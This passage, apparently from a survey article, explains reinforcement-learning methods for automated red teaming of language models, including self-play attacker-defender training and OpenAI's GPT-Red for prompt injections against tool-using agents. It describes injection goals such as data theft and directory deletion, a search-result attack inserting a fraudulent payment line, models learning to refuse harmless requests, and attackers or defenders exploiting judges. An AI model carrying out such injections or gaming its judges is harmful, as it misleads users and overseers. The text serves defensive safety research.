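Partial credit can also come from comparing failed attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, a feedback model compares each new injection with the best one so far and gives the new one credit if it rates it more likely to work. Attacks that would all have earned zero can then receive different rewards. But the feedback model is given only the injections and the task they appear in, not the target's responses, so its ratings are predictions. An attacker could learn to write injections that rate well but fail, though the reward also depends on actual success.

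Rewarding the attacker for something easier than attacking can distract it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives −0.2 for output too badly formatted to contain a usable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even this small penalty has a large effect when no attack in the group succeeds. In a group of eight with no successes and two badly formatted outputs, those two get −1.73 each and the six ordinary failures get +0.58 each. This pushes the attacker as hard towards correct formatting as it would towards a real success. That is useful early in training, but once the attacker formats its output reliably, every output in a group without a success scores 0, and the attacker again learns nothing from that group.

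A more precise intermediate reward uses the target's probabilities. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) trains its attacker with GRPO and the propensity bound, a method from the research lab Transluce. A second model, the proposal model, answers each prompt in a way that readily shows the unwanted behaviour. The reward is

λS + log p(y) − log q(y),

where y is the proposal model's response, S its score for the behaviour, and λ a weight. The target would write that response with probability p(y), and the proposal model with probability q(y). The reward is high if the response shows the behaviour and the target was nearly as likely to write it.

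Suppose λS is 10, log q is −20 and log p is −60, so the reward is −30. If a better prompt raises log p to −45, the reward rises to −15, because the target has become about three million times more likely to give this response. Sampling a few replies from the target might have missed this improvement, because they could all have been refusals with both prompts. Once the attacker starts to succeed, the target's own replies become informative too, so the program also scores one of those and uses the higher reward. The method requires the target's probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually don't.

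### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Without a penalty for drifting, an attacker that wants only the highest expected reward should write its single best attack every time. The penalty softens this but doesn't remove it. Mathematically, the attacker that maximises the penalised objective writes each attack with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · e^(R(x)/β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two attacks, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 80%. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the ideal attacker writes the first about 2.7 (e) times as often as the second. If β is 0.01, it writes the first about 22,000 (e^10) times as often. With a weak penalty, then, the attacker almost always writes the first attack, even though it is only slightly more successful. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it does so by keeping the attacker close to the starting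 model, which may be bad at attacking.

Hong and colleagues tried several values of β and found none that produced attacks that were both varied and successful. According to them, a second cause is that the objective doesn't reward trying anything new, so an attacker can settle on the first few attacks that work and never discover others that work equally well. Making the attacker's choice of words more random helped, but not nearly enough. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports the same problem, with automated red teamers often repeating known strategies or producing novel attacks that didn't work.

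### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two curiosity rewards for attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier ones. One is based on overlap in wording and the other on similarity in meaning. The curiosity reward shrinks each time the attacker reuses an approach, so a new attack can earn more total reward than a repeated one even if it is slightly less successful. A separate bonus encourages the attacker to stay unpredictable.

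The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters. Against two chatbots trained to follow instructions, curiosity increased the share of toxic replies and the variety of attacks. When the task was to continue film reviews, curiosity increased variety without reducing success. The unpredictability bonus alone did little, which supports the idea that an attacker needs a record of its past attacks to explore well.

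The same attacker found 196 prompts that made Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training, give replies the classifier considered toxic. The four examples printed with this result are unconvincing. In one, the model tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model, and the classifier gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, the model declines to talk about college football, saying it isn't a real sport. These replies are strange but hardly toxic, so curiosity may partly have led the attacker to new ways of fooling the classifier.

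### Separating the goal from the attack

Beutel and colleagues first have a language model brainstorm hundreds of goals, each with its own test of success, and then train the attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given. The goals don't have to work as attacks, so an ordinary model can supply them. Because the goal keeps changing, a single trick is less likely to be rewarded every time. The attacker also gets more reward if its attack stays close in meaning to a simple example written for that goal.

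An attacker can still pursue different goals in the same way, for instance by always requesting a satirical newspaper column. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the attacker write five attacks for each goal, one after another. It is shown its earlier attempts and gets a higher reward when the next one differs from them. They represent each attack as a vector, remove the part that encodes the goal, and compare what remains, so that the reward is for changing the style rather than the subject.

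The attacker's reward is the product of its scores for success, variety and brevity, rather than their sum. Ignoring brevity, an attack that scores 1 for success and 0.1 for variety gets a reward of 0.1, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. If the scores were added, the rewards would be 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker would have little incentive to stop repeating an attack that works.

The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The success rates are shares of attempts, and higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

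| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no RL | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

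The success rate of the attacker with curiosity rewards varied so much between its three training runs (by 42 percentage points either way) that the average is a poor guide. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation system that flags any unsafe reply, so they overstate how often the attackers with separate goals met those goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the particular goal, the success rate was 15% for the single-attempt method and only 3% for the methods with several attempts. These attackers had largely learned to get unsafe replies from the target regardless of the goal.

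The reward probably explains this. For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues averaged the moderation score and the score for meeting the goal, so an attack unrelated to the goal could still earn half the reward for success. Multiplying these two scores as well might have prevented that, but it would also have made rewards rarer.

For prompt injections, the goal's own test was the only measure of success, so this shortcut didn't exist. The prompted attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, and the trained ones in 32% to 42%. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20. These results are stronger evidence for separate goals than the jailbreak results. The test was also harder, because the attackers trained on web pages but had to plant their injections in the output of software tools.

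### Exploring strategies

Auto-RT trains an attacker to invent strategies instead of individual attacks. One model writes a general strategy, such as a kind of fictional framing, and a second model applies it to each harmful request. Only the first model is trained, and it is rewarded for strategies that work on many requests, so a successful strategy should reveal a broader weakness than a single successful prompt.

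Before running the target, Auto-RT checks that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. This saves queries and prevents the attacker from being rewarded for variety alone. The 2026 conference version of *Auto-RT* calls this technique "Dynamic Strategy Pruning".

Liu and colleagues tested Auto-RT on 16 open models. For each method, they picked the 100 strategies that worked best on requests held back from training, then averaged those strategies' success rates on the same requests. This makes the absolute rates too high, but the comparison between methods is still informative. Auto-RT averaged 38.4% and plain RL 21.8%. The conference abstract describes the improvement as "up to 16.63%", but in the 2025 results that figure is the average gain over plain RL, in percentage points,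 and the largest gain was 42 points.

The largest gain was against Gemma 2 2B, where plain RL reached 6%. Early checks alone raised this to 7%, the weakened copy alone to 25%, and the two together to 48%. Against Llama 3 8B, all four versions scored about 15%, so neither technique helped much. On R2D2, a model trained to resist automated attacks, prompting the attacker with a few examples did best, at 27% compared with Auto-RT's 12%.

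The researchers also defended each target against the strategies from the first round and attacked it again. Auto-RT's average success rate in the second round was 38.2%, barely changed from the first. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates written by people, outperformed Auto-RT in the first round with 55.2% but fell to 17.9% in the second. The second-round rate matters more to a developer who plans to repair weaknesses and test again, and it measures useful variety more directly than comparing wording does.

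### Learning which instructions to give

RL can also train a small program that instructs the attacker, without changing the attacker's own weights. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built one at the bank Capital One, described in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They used a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. WildTeaming, the method that introduced the collection, combines these at random and prompts an attacker model to write an attack from each combination. Pairs of one request and one tactic alone number more than 670 million, so most random attempts are wasted.

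Zymet and colleagues replace the random choice with a contextual bandit, an RL method that chooses among options, gets a reward for its choice, and updates its estimates. In each round, the bandit considers 500 random combinations. A network with just 2,201 weights estimates each one's chance of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. The bandit then draws a random score from each estimate's range and picks the combination with the highest score.

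For example, suppose the bandit is choosing between two combinations. The network gives A a 50% chance of success with a standard deviation of 5 points, and B a 30% chance with a standard deviation of 30. B would draw the higher score about a quarter of the time, and the bandit would try it and test the low estimate. As evidence accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks and the bandit relies more on its estimates. Since the network receives numerical summaries of what requests and tactics mean, a success also raises its estimates for similar ones.

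The researchers tried a "subtle" bandit, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts per target, and the success rates below are shares of those attempts.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Different requests that succeeded | Similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25% | 2,408 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Subtle | 36% | 3,021 | 0.27 |
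| Mistral 7B | Aggressive | 57% | 2,613 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 9% | 864 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtle | 16% | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | Aggressive | 45% | 1,052 | 0.35 |

The aggressive bandit had by far the most successes, but the subtle one found more requests that the target would answer. Against Llama, the aggressive bandit succeeded 4,500 times with only 1,052 different requests, or about four times each. The subtle version is more useful to a team that wants to know where a model is weak, even though its success rate is much lower.

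The experiment also gives some support to starting with easier targets. A subtle bandit trained on Mistral, the easier model, and then used on Llama without further training succeeded 18% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on Llama itself. An aggressive bandit transferred the same way succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 45% for one trained directly on Llama, so training on the easier model did not fully replace training on the harder one.

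On HarmBench, the bandit found a successful attack for every request against Mistral and 93% of requests against Llama. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 98% against Mistral and 67% against Llama. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the bandit trained for 10,000 rounds and then had up to 150 attempts per request, and that the rivals' figures came from earlier publications. The bandit chooses only from tactics that people have already recorded. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo can find new ones.

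### One attacker for unfamiliar goals

Developers' concerns change faster than they can train a new attacker for each one, so researchers at NVIDIA trained a single attacker that accepts any goal described in ordinary language. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a large language model turns each goal into specific examples, possible ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging success. They trained the attacker, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on about 36,000 prompts built from this material. For a new goal, the large language model prepares the same kinds of material, and the attacker is not retrained.

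The trained attacker's success rate on new goals was 29%, only eight percentage points above the untrained model's. This was the version that did best in validation tests on familiar goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals, but a developer relying on the validation results would not have chosen it, so 29% is the fairer estimate.

Performance on some new goals peaked after the first pass through the training data, while performance on familiar goals kept improving until the third pass. The attacker was probably becoming too specialised. On a few new goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the large model had changed the goal while elaborating it. The attacker then pursued one goal while the detector looked for another. More training can't fix that, so somebody has to check the generated descriptions.

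Attackers trained on many goals still repeated themselves. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. An extra reward for diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Training on many goals did seem to reduce cheating. An attacker trained on a single goal, with a fixed detector as the judge, more often found ways to satisfy the detector without a real attack.

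### Looking for other undesired behaviour

A model can also invent facts, or behave strangely in ways that nobody thought to prohibit. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, Transluce and other institutions, train attackers called investigators to look for such behaviour as well as jailbreaks. An investigator receives a description of a response and has to write a prompt that produces it. The researchers begin with an exact piece of text as the desired response.

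It is easier to run the target on a prompt than to work out which prompt would produce a given response, so Li and colleagues give the target many ordinary prompts, record its responses, and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. This teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right subject. They then have it write several prompts for each response and train it to prefer those that make the target more likely to give that response. Because the target's probability of giving the response can always be compared across prompts, the investigator learns something even when none of them produces it.

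This training also led to mode collapse. Some investigators learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little. Li and colleagues responded by training a series of investigators, each with the reward

log p(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y).

The first term measures how likely prompt x makes response y. In the second term, p_prev is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the earlier investigators would write one prompt with probability e^−5 and another with probability e^−50. The familiar prompt gets a bonus of 0.5 and the unfamiliar one gets 5, so the unfamiliar prompt scores higher even if it makes the response 50 times less likely. After the first investigator had settled on repetition, the next one learned to start with a heading or summary that leads naturally to the desired text.

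Many behaviours can't be specified as exact text, such as repeating the common misconception that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood. To test for this, Li and colleagues first train a model to write responses that make the claim, then use the investigator to find prompts that lead the target to such a response. The investigators elicited hallucinations 85% of the time and abnormal behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80% of the time. They succeeded on 100% of a set of harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B.

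Transluce has since applied the propensity bound to behaviours too rare for ordinary sampling to find. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, says its agents write realistic prompts for open models including Llama and Qwen. An optimised prompt shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes early experiments that vary one feature of a discovered scenario at a time to find which features the behaviour depends on.

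## Training attacker and defender together

An attacker trained against a fixed target can become outdated as soon as the developer repairs that target, and the repaired target has only learned to resist existing attacks. Several research groups therefore train the two models together, so that each has to keep adapting to the other.

### The zero-sum game

Liu and colleagues (not the team behind Auto-RT) base their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, on a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker writes a prompt x, the defender gives a response y, and a judge sets the defender's reward r(x, y). An unsafe response earns −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe, helpful answer more than 0. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it tries to minimise the expected reward E[r(x, y)] while the defender tries to maximise it.

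A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The table shows the defender's reward in a small version of the game, where a helpful answer earns 1.

| Defender's strategy | Attacker sends a disguised harmful request | Attacker sends a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1 | 1 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
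| Refuse only harmful requests | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, the attacker sends the harmful request and the defender refuses only harmful requests. Both players get 0, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Answering everything can't be part of an equilibrium, because the attacker would send the harmful request and the defender would then do better by refusing it.

Liu and colleagues prove that at any Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If the defender gave an unsafe response to one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would earn −1. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the defender must be earning −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so their strategies would not be an equilibrium.

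### What the guarantee depends on

In this theorem, "safe" means that the judge rates the response as safe. If the judge fails to detect dangerous chemistry in a short story, a defender at equilibrium may still write the story.

The proof also requires that the attacker can send any prompt, because it relies on the attacker finding one that works. But Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites requests from a fixed collection, and it loses reward if it turns a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse. Training also penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. Attacks that it would almost never write have no influence on training.

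Liu and colleagues treat some of these extra rewards as limits on each player's strategies, and argue that the theorem still holds within those limits. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. That excludes the refuse-everything strategy used in the proof, so the argument needs another safe strategy, such as refusing only harmful requests and answering the others safely.

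The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. By the end of training, their defender responded safely to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. But the finished 7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful responses to 49% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, so an attacker able to write those prompts could easily have beaten the model.

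*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection, that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the best possible answer to prompt A earns 0.5. On prompt B, the defender gives a helpful answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and a harmful answer worth −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The attacker prefers A, where the defender earns less, so this can be a Nash equilibrium even though the defender sometimes answers B harmfully.

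Wen and colleagues instead use a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. If a safe response is always available, this rules out the occasional harmful answer to B. But this equilibrium is harder to reach by training, because the defender gets no feedback on prompts it never sees.

### Why a defender learns to refuse everything

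Refusing everything is also an equilibrium in the table. The defender can't score above 0 against a harmful request, and the attacker scores 0 whatever it sends. The theorem therefore allows a defender that is safe but useless. The attacker also has no reason to send harmless requests, so the defender gets no practice at answering them.

Something close to this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting its prompts. It almost eliminated harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

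Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. Afterwards, it answered only 49.6% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in WildJailbreak, down from 99.2%. It still answered 99.6% of those in XSTest, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the drop.

The usual remedy is to include harmless requests in training and penalize the defender for refusing them. In Self-RedTeam, half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look harmful so that the defender refuses. The defender gets one reward for a safe response and another for deciding correctly whether to refuse. If each reward is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows.

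| Request | Defender's response | Safety | Refusal decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives safe advice without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answers safely | +1 | +1 | 2 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender earns 1 point on average by refusing everything, 0 by complying with everything, and 2 by refusing only the harmful requests. It gets no credit for answering a harmful request with safe advice, even though this may be more useful than a refusal.

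### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for attacker and defender. A round goes as follows:

1. The model receives the attacker's instructions and an original request. It reasons privately and then rewrites the request.
2. The same model receives the defender's instructions and the rewritten request, but not the attacker's reasoning. It reasons privately and responds.
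3. A judge model labels the request as harmful or harmless, the response as harmful or harmless, and the response as a refusal or an answer.
4. The training algorithm compares each role's rewards with others for the same role, then updates the shared weights.

The defender also receives half of the original requests without rewriting. Joint training takes 44–48% longer than training a defender alone on fixed prompts, but needs no extra graphics memory.

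An attacker seems to keep its methods varied when the defender also learns. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time.

Self-play alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen2.5 14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding examples of ordinary conversation to the training raised the win rate to 38.1%, but WildJailbreak's disguised requests then succeeded 37% of the time, up from 27%. The private reasoning mattered most for Llama 3.1 8B. When trained without it, the model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6% under the full method.

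Other researchers object to sharing the weights. Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks under the attacker's instructions is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Both teams got better results with separate models, but they also changed other parts of the method, so their comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the models.

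### Separate models updated in turn

MAGIC keeps two models and freezes one while it trains the other. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on examples covering 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training then alternates between two phases:

1. **Defender's turn.** The frozen attacker writes one attack, and the defender writes a group of responses. GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, reinforces the better ones.
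2. **Attacker's turn.** The attacker writes a group of attacks based on one request, and the frozen defender responds to each. GRPO reinforces the attacks that gave the defender the lowest rewards.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, switching every ten training steps. The Microsoft team first trains the attacker alone, because the defender dominates when both models start untrained. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and a dominant defender has little to learn from.

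Removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't solve this problem. An uncensored Llama 3.1 8B got GPT-4.1 to comply with 14% of HarmBench's requests using a single message, while a trained Qwen2.5 7B attacker succeeded on 69.5%.

AdvGRPO scores the attacker on the quality of its prompt and on the harm in the defender's response. It scores the defender for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on harmless ones. It normalises each kind of score before combining them, so that a score with a wider range doesn't dominate the total. For example, if harm scores within a group ranged from 0 to 1 and prompt scores only from 0.45 to 0.55, differences in the raw total would come almost entirely from the harm scores.

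The defender might fool the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues give it no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because the change of script might confuse the judge without making the response safer.

They tested the parts of the method by removing one at a time, with three training runs for each version. Without the attacker's head start, the average success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. But the standard deviation between runs of that version was about 17 percentage points, so three runs are weak evidence for the size of the head start's benefit.

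AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of pretexts, even though the defender was learning too. Two methods that encourage more varied word choices didn't fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. They think the lack of variety may explain why their defender did less well against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### A judge that learns too

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all use a fixed judge, so the attacker and defender can both learn to exploit its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well. It updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, and repeats the cycle.

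The attacker is rewarded for attacks that break several different models and penalized for attacks that resemble its earlier successful ones. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe response that offers useful guidance. Unlike Self-RedTeam's refusal reward, this scoring encourages the defender to answer harmful requests with safe advice.

The judge learns to sort responses into the same three categories. Its training examples come from the latest attacks and responses, and a majority vote among several expert models decides the correct labels. The judge isn't trained on either player's reward because that would give it an incentive to favor that player.

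Voting helps only if the experts make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the judge learns those mistakes.

Tan and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy rose steadily on a test set of 3,000 examples. The set included only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, so it probably left out many of the ambiguous cases where a judge is most likely to fail.

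After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The model's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions changed by less than one percentage point. The main tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so they don't measure whether the defender became too cautious.

### The case against a zero-sum game

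Paulus and colleagues argue that attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite goals. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish. The defender has failed, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In a zero-sum game, that failure is a win for the attacker, which could keep winning this way without ever obtaining harmful help. The defender would then get little practice against real jailbreaks.

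The AdvGame method gives the attacker a narrower goal. When the original request is harmful, the attacker wins if the defender complies. When the request is harmless, the attacker wins if the defender politely refuses it as if it were harmful. In both cases the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so it gets no reward for gibberish. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request automatically loses to one that preserves it.

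AdvGame trains the attacker and defender at the same time, as separate models. Its judge compares two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each. The training algorithm makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Paulus and colleagues expect comparisons to be more reliable than scores because a judge may score inconsistently from one request to the next, yet still recognise which of two responses is safer.

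The argument about gibberish is convincing, but the experiments don't test it in isolation. The closest test is a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and individual scores, as MAGIC does. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. But this version uses both separate models and a game that isn't zero-sum, so either change could explain the lower success rate.

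Other design choices had large effects. The full method, which uses a running average of each model's recent weights to generate the training examples, had an attack success rate of 8.5%. The rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored responses individually, and to 49.5% when the latest weights generated the examples instead.

### Gains in resistance and their cost

Four of the methods have results for Qwen2.5 7B on WildJailbreak. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded and the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered, before and after training.

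| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |

The untrained model is the same in every row, but its measured failure rate ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, so results from different rows are not directly comparable. Comparisons are fairer between methods that one team tested in the same way. Paulus and colleagues measured attack success rates of 41.1% against Self-RedTeam and 8.5% against AdvGame, and Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% against Self-RedTeam and 19.8% against MAGIC.

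Differences in testing also explain most of AdvGRPO's apparent lead on XSTest. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's, a figure they took from Paulus and colleagues. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel's test and 82.4% in Paulus's, so neither method changed the score much.

The stronger AdvGRPO attacker produced a defender that resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. Some of its extra resistance may therefore come from general caution.

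Adaptive attacks are a harder test. Paulus and colleagues found that the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises one attack, fell from 45.0% to 7.2% against the Qwen model on HarmBench. GCG, which searches for token strings that needn't make sense, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender never trained against such strings.

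With GPT-4o as the judge, Wen and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate against MAGIC fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own attack strategies, fell from 75.0% to 54.7%. These smaller gains are more informative than most of their other results, because in those tests the judge was the same model that had supplied the training rewards.

MAGIC, AdvGRPO and AdvGame barely changed general knowledge, each keeping the 7B model within 0.2 percentage points of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Other side effects depended more on the model. MAGIC lowered Qwen2.5 14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.1% to 31.0%. After training with AdvGame, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

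Results differ on how the defender benefits when its attacker also learns. Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 37% of the time after self-play and 51% after training on fixed prompts, with the conversation examples included in both cases. In AdvGame, the attack success rate was 8.5% with a learning attacker and 16.6% with one that had learned only the output format. But in MAGIC, the rate was 19.8% with a learning attacker and 12.7% with a frozen one. The defender trained against the frozen attacker, however, answered fewer harmless requests (91.6% instead of 96.8%) and did much worse on AlpacaEval 2. A learning attacker may therefore improve the balance between safety and usefulness without always making the defender harder to break.

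### Small models and familiar tests

The defenders in these studies were open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Much larger models may start with better safety training and fewer easy weaknesses, which would leave the attacker with fewer successes to learn from. But larger models may also be better at writing attacks. The results don't show which effect would matter more.

The test prompts also resemble the training prompts. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame start from plain requests in WildJailbreak and test on disguised requests from the same dataset. The tests mainly measure whether a chatbot will produce harmful text, not whether an agent with tools will obey an injected instruction to forward a file.

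Most of the training covers single exchanges, and longer conversations remain a weakness. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns, succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 7B model 80% of the time, down from 88% before training.

The KataGo experiments suggest also testing the finished defender by training a new attacker against it. The main evaluations instead used existing search methods or an attacker from the same training run.

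The training runs were also short. Self-RedTeam's took about two to four hours on four GPUs, and AdvGame's were limited to 48 hours on sixteen. These runs can't show whether the attacker and defender would keep improving with much longer training or start to repeat old strategies.

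## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a frontier lab

The self-play studies described so far trained small models for hours or days, mostly on single exchanges with a chatbot. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, uses self-play on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained it mainly to write prompt injections against agents that browse the web, read email and edit code.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of automated red teaming with reinforcement learning on the agent in its Atlas browser. Over the six months before it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used their attacks in training each new production model. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

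OpenAI wanted a "drop-in" red teamer that could take on a new target, harness or goal without retraining. It also wanted the red teamer to vary its attacks and stay within the limits of a real attacker.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red can alter either a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. If the target is searching the web, GPT-Red might replace one search result. If the target is making slides, it might add or edit a few downloaded market reports. It can't alter privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. The training program usually sets where the attack goes and may also require a certain format or length.

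GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the text it will edit. It can also test a limited number of drafts on the target, and the feedback often includes the target's probabilities. OpenAI calls this black-box access, although it is gray-box by Shi and colleagues' definition.

A stranger attacking a company's email assistant would rarely have that information, although the threat model is realistic about what an attacker can change. Giving the attacker this extra knowledge suits a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it means GPT-Red's success rates probably overstate what an equally skilled outsider could achieve.

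The threat model leaves out attacks that span more than one tool response. For example, someone who controls two websites could make each confirm the other's false claim, but an attacker limited to one tool response can't practice this.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI already had a large stock of tasks for teaching its models to use tools. The training program turns a task into an attack environment by interrupting the target partway through and letting the attacker edit part of what the target is about to read. OpenAI can convert new kinds of tasks the same way, so the attacker's training can expand as the production models gain abilities.

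| The target's task | What GPT-Red can edit |
|---|---|
| Browsing the web | The text of one page |
| Using connected services such as Gmail or Google Calendar | An email or the description of an event |
| Calling functions that a developer has defined | One output that contains untrusted content |
| Coding | Selected local files or a tool output |
| Operating a computer through screenshots | A limited area of a web page, such as a banner advertisement |
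| Retrieving documents and web results | An image that it adds or replaces |

The goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. For the last two kinds of task in the table, GPT-Red can use an image generator and must submit a finished image. If it replaces an image that the target needs, the new one must preserve the relevant facts. In one example, it made a convincing coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for sending out stolen data.

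Direct injections and jailbreaks have separate environments. In the direct injection environment, the attacker writes one message to try to make the target break a rule set by a higher-priority message. In the jailbreak environment, the attacker steers a conversation, sometimes over several turns, from a harmless request such as debugging software to a forbidden one such as writing malware.

### One round of training

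In one of OpenAI's printed examples, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp. The attack sits in a web search result, and GPT-5.1 responds by adding a line that tells parents to wire their fees to the attacker's bank account. A training round on this task would have seven steps:

1. The program selects the conversation, the starting files and one of the defenders.
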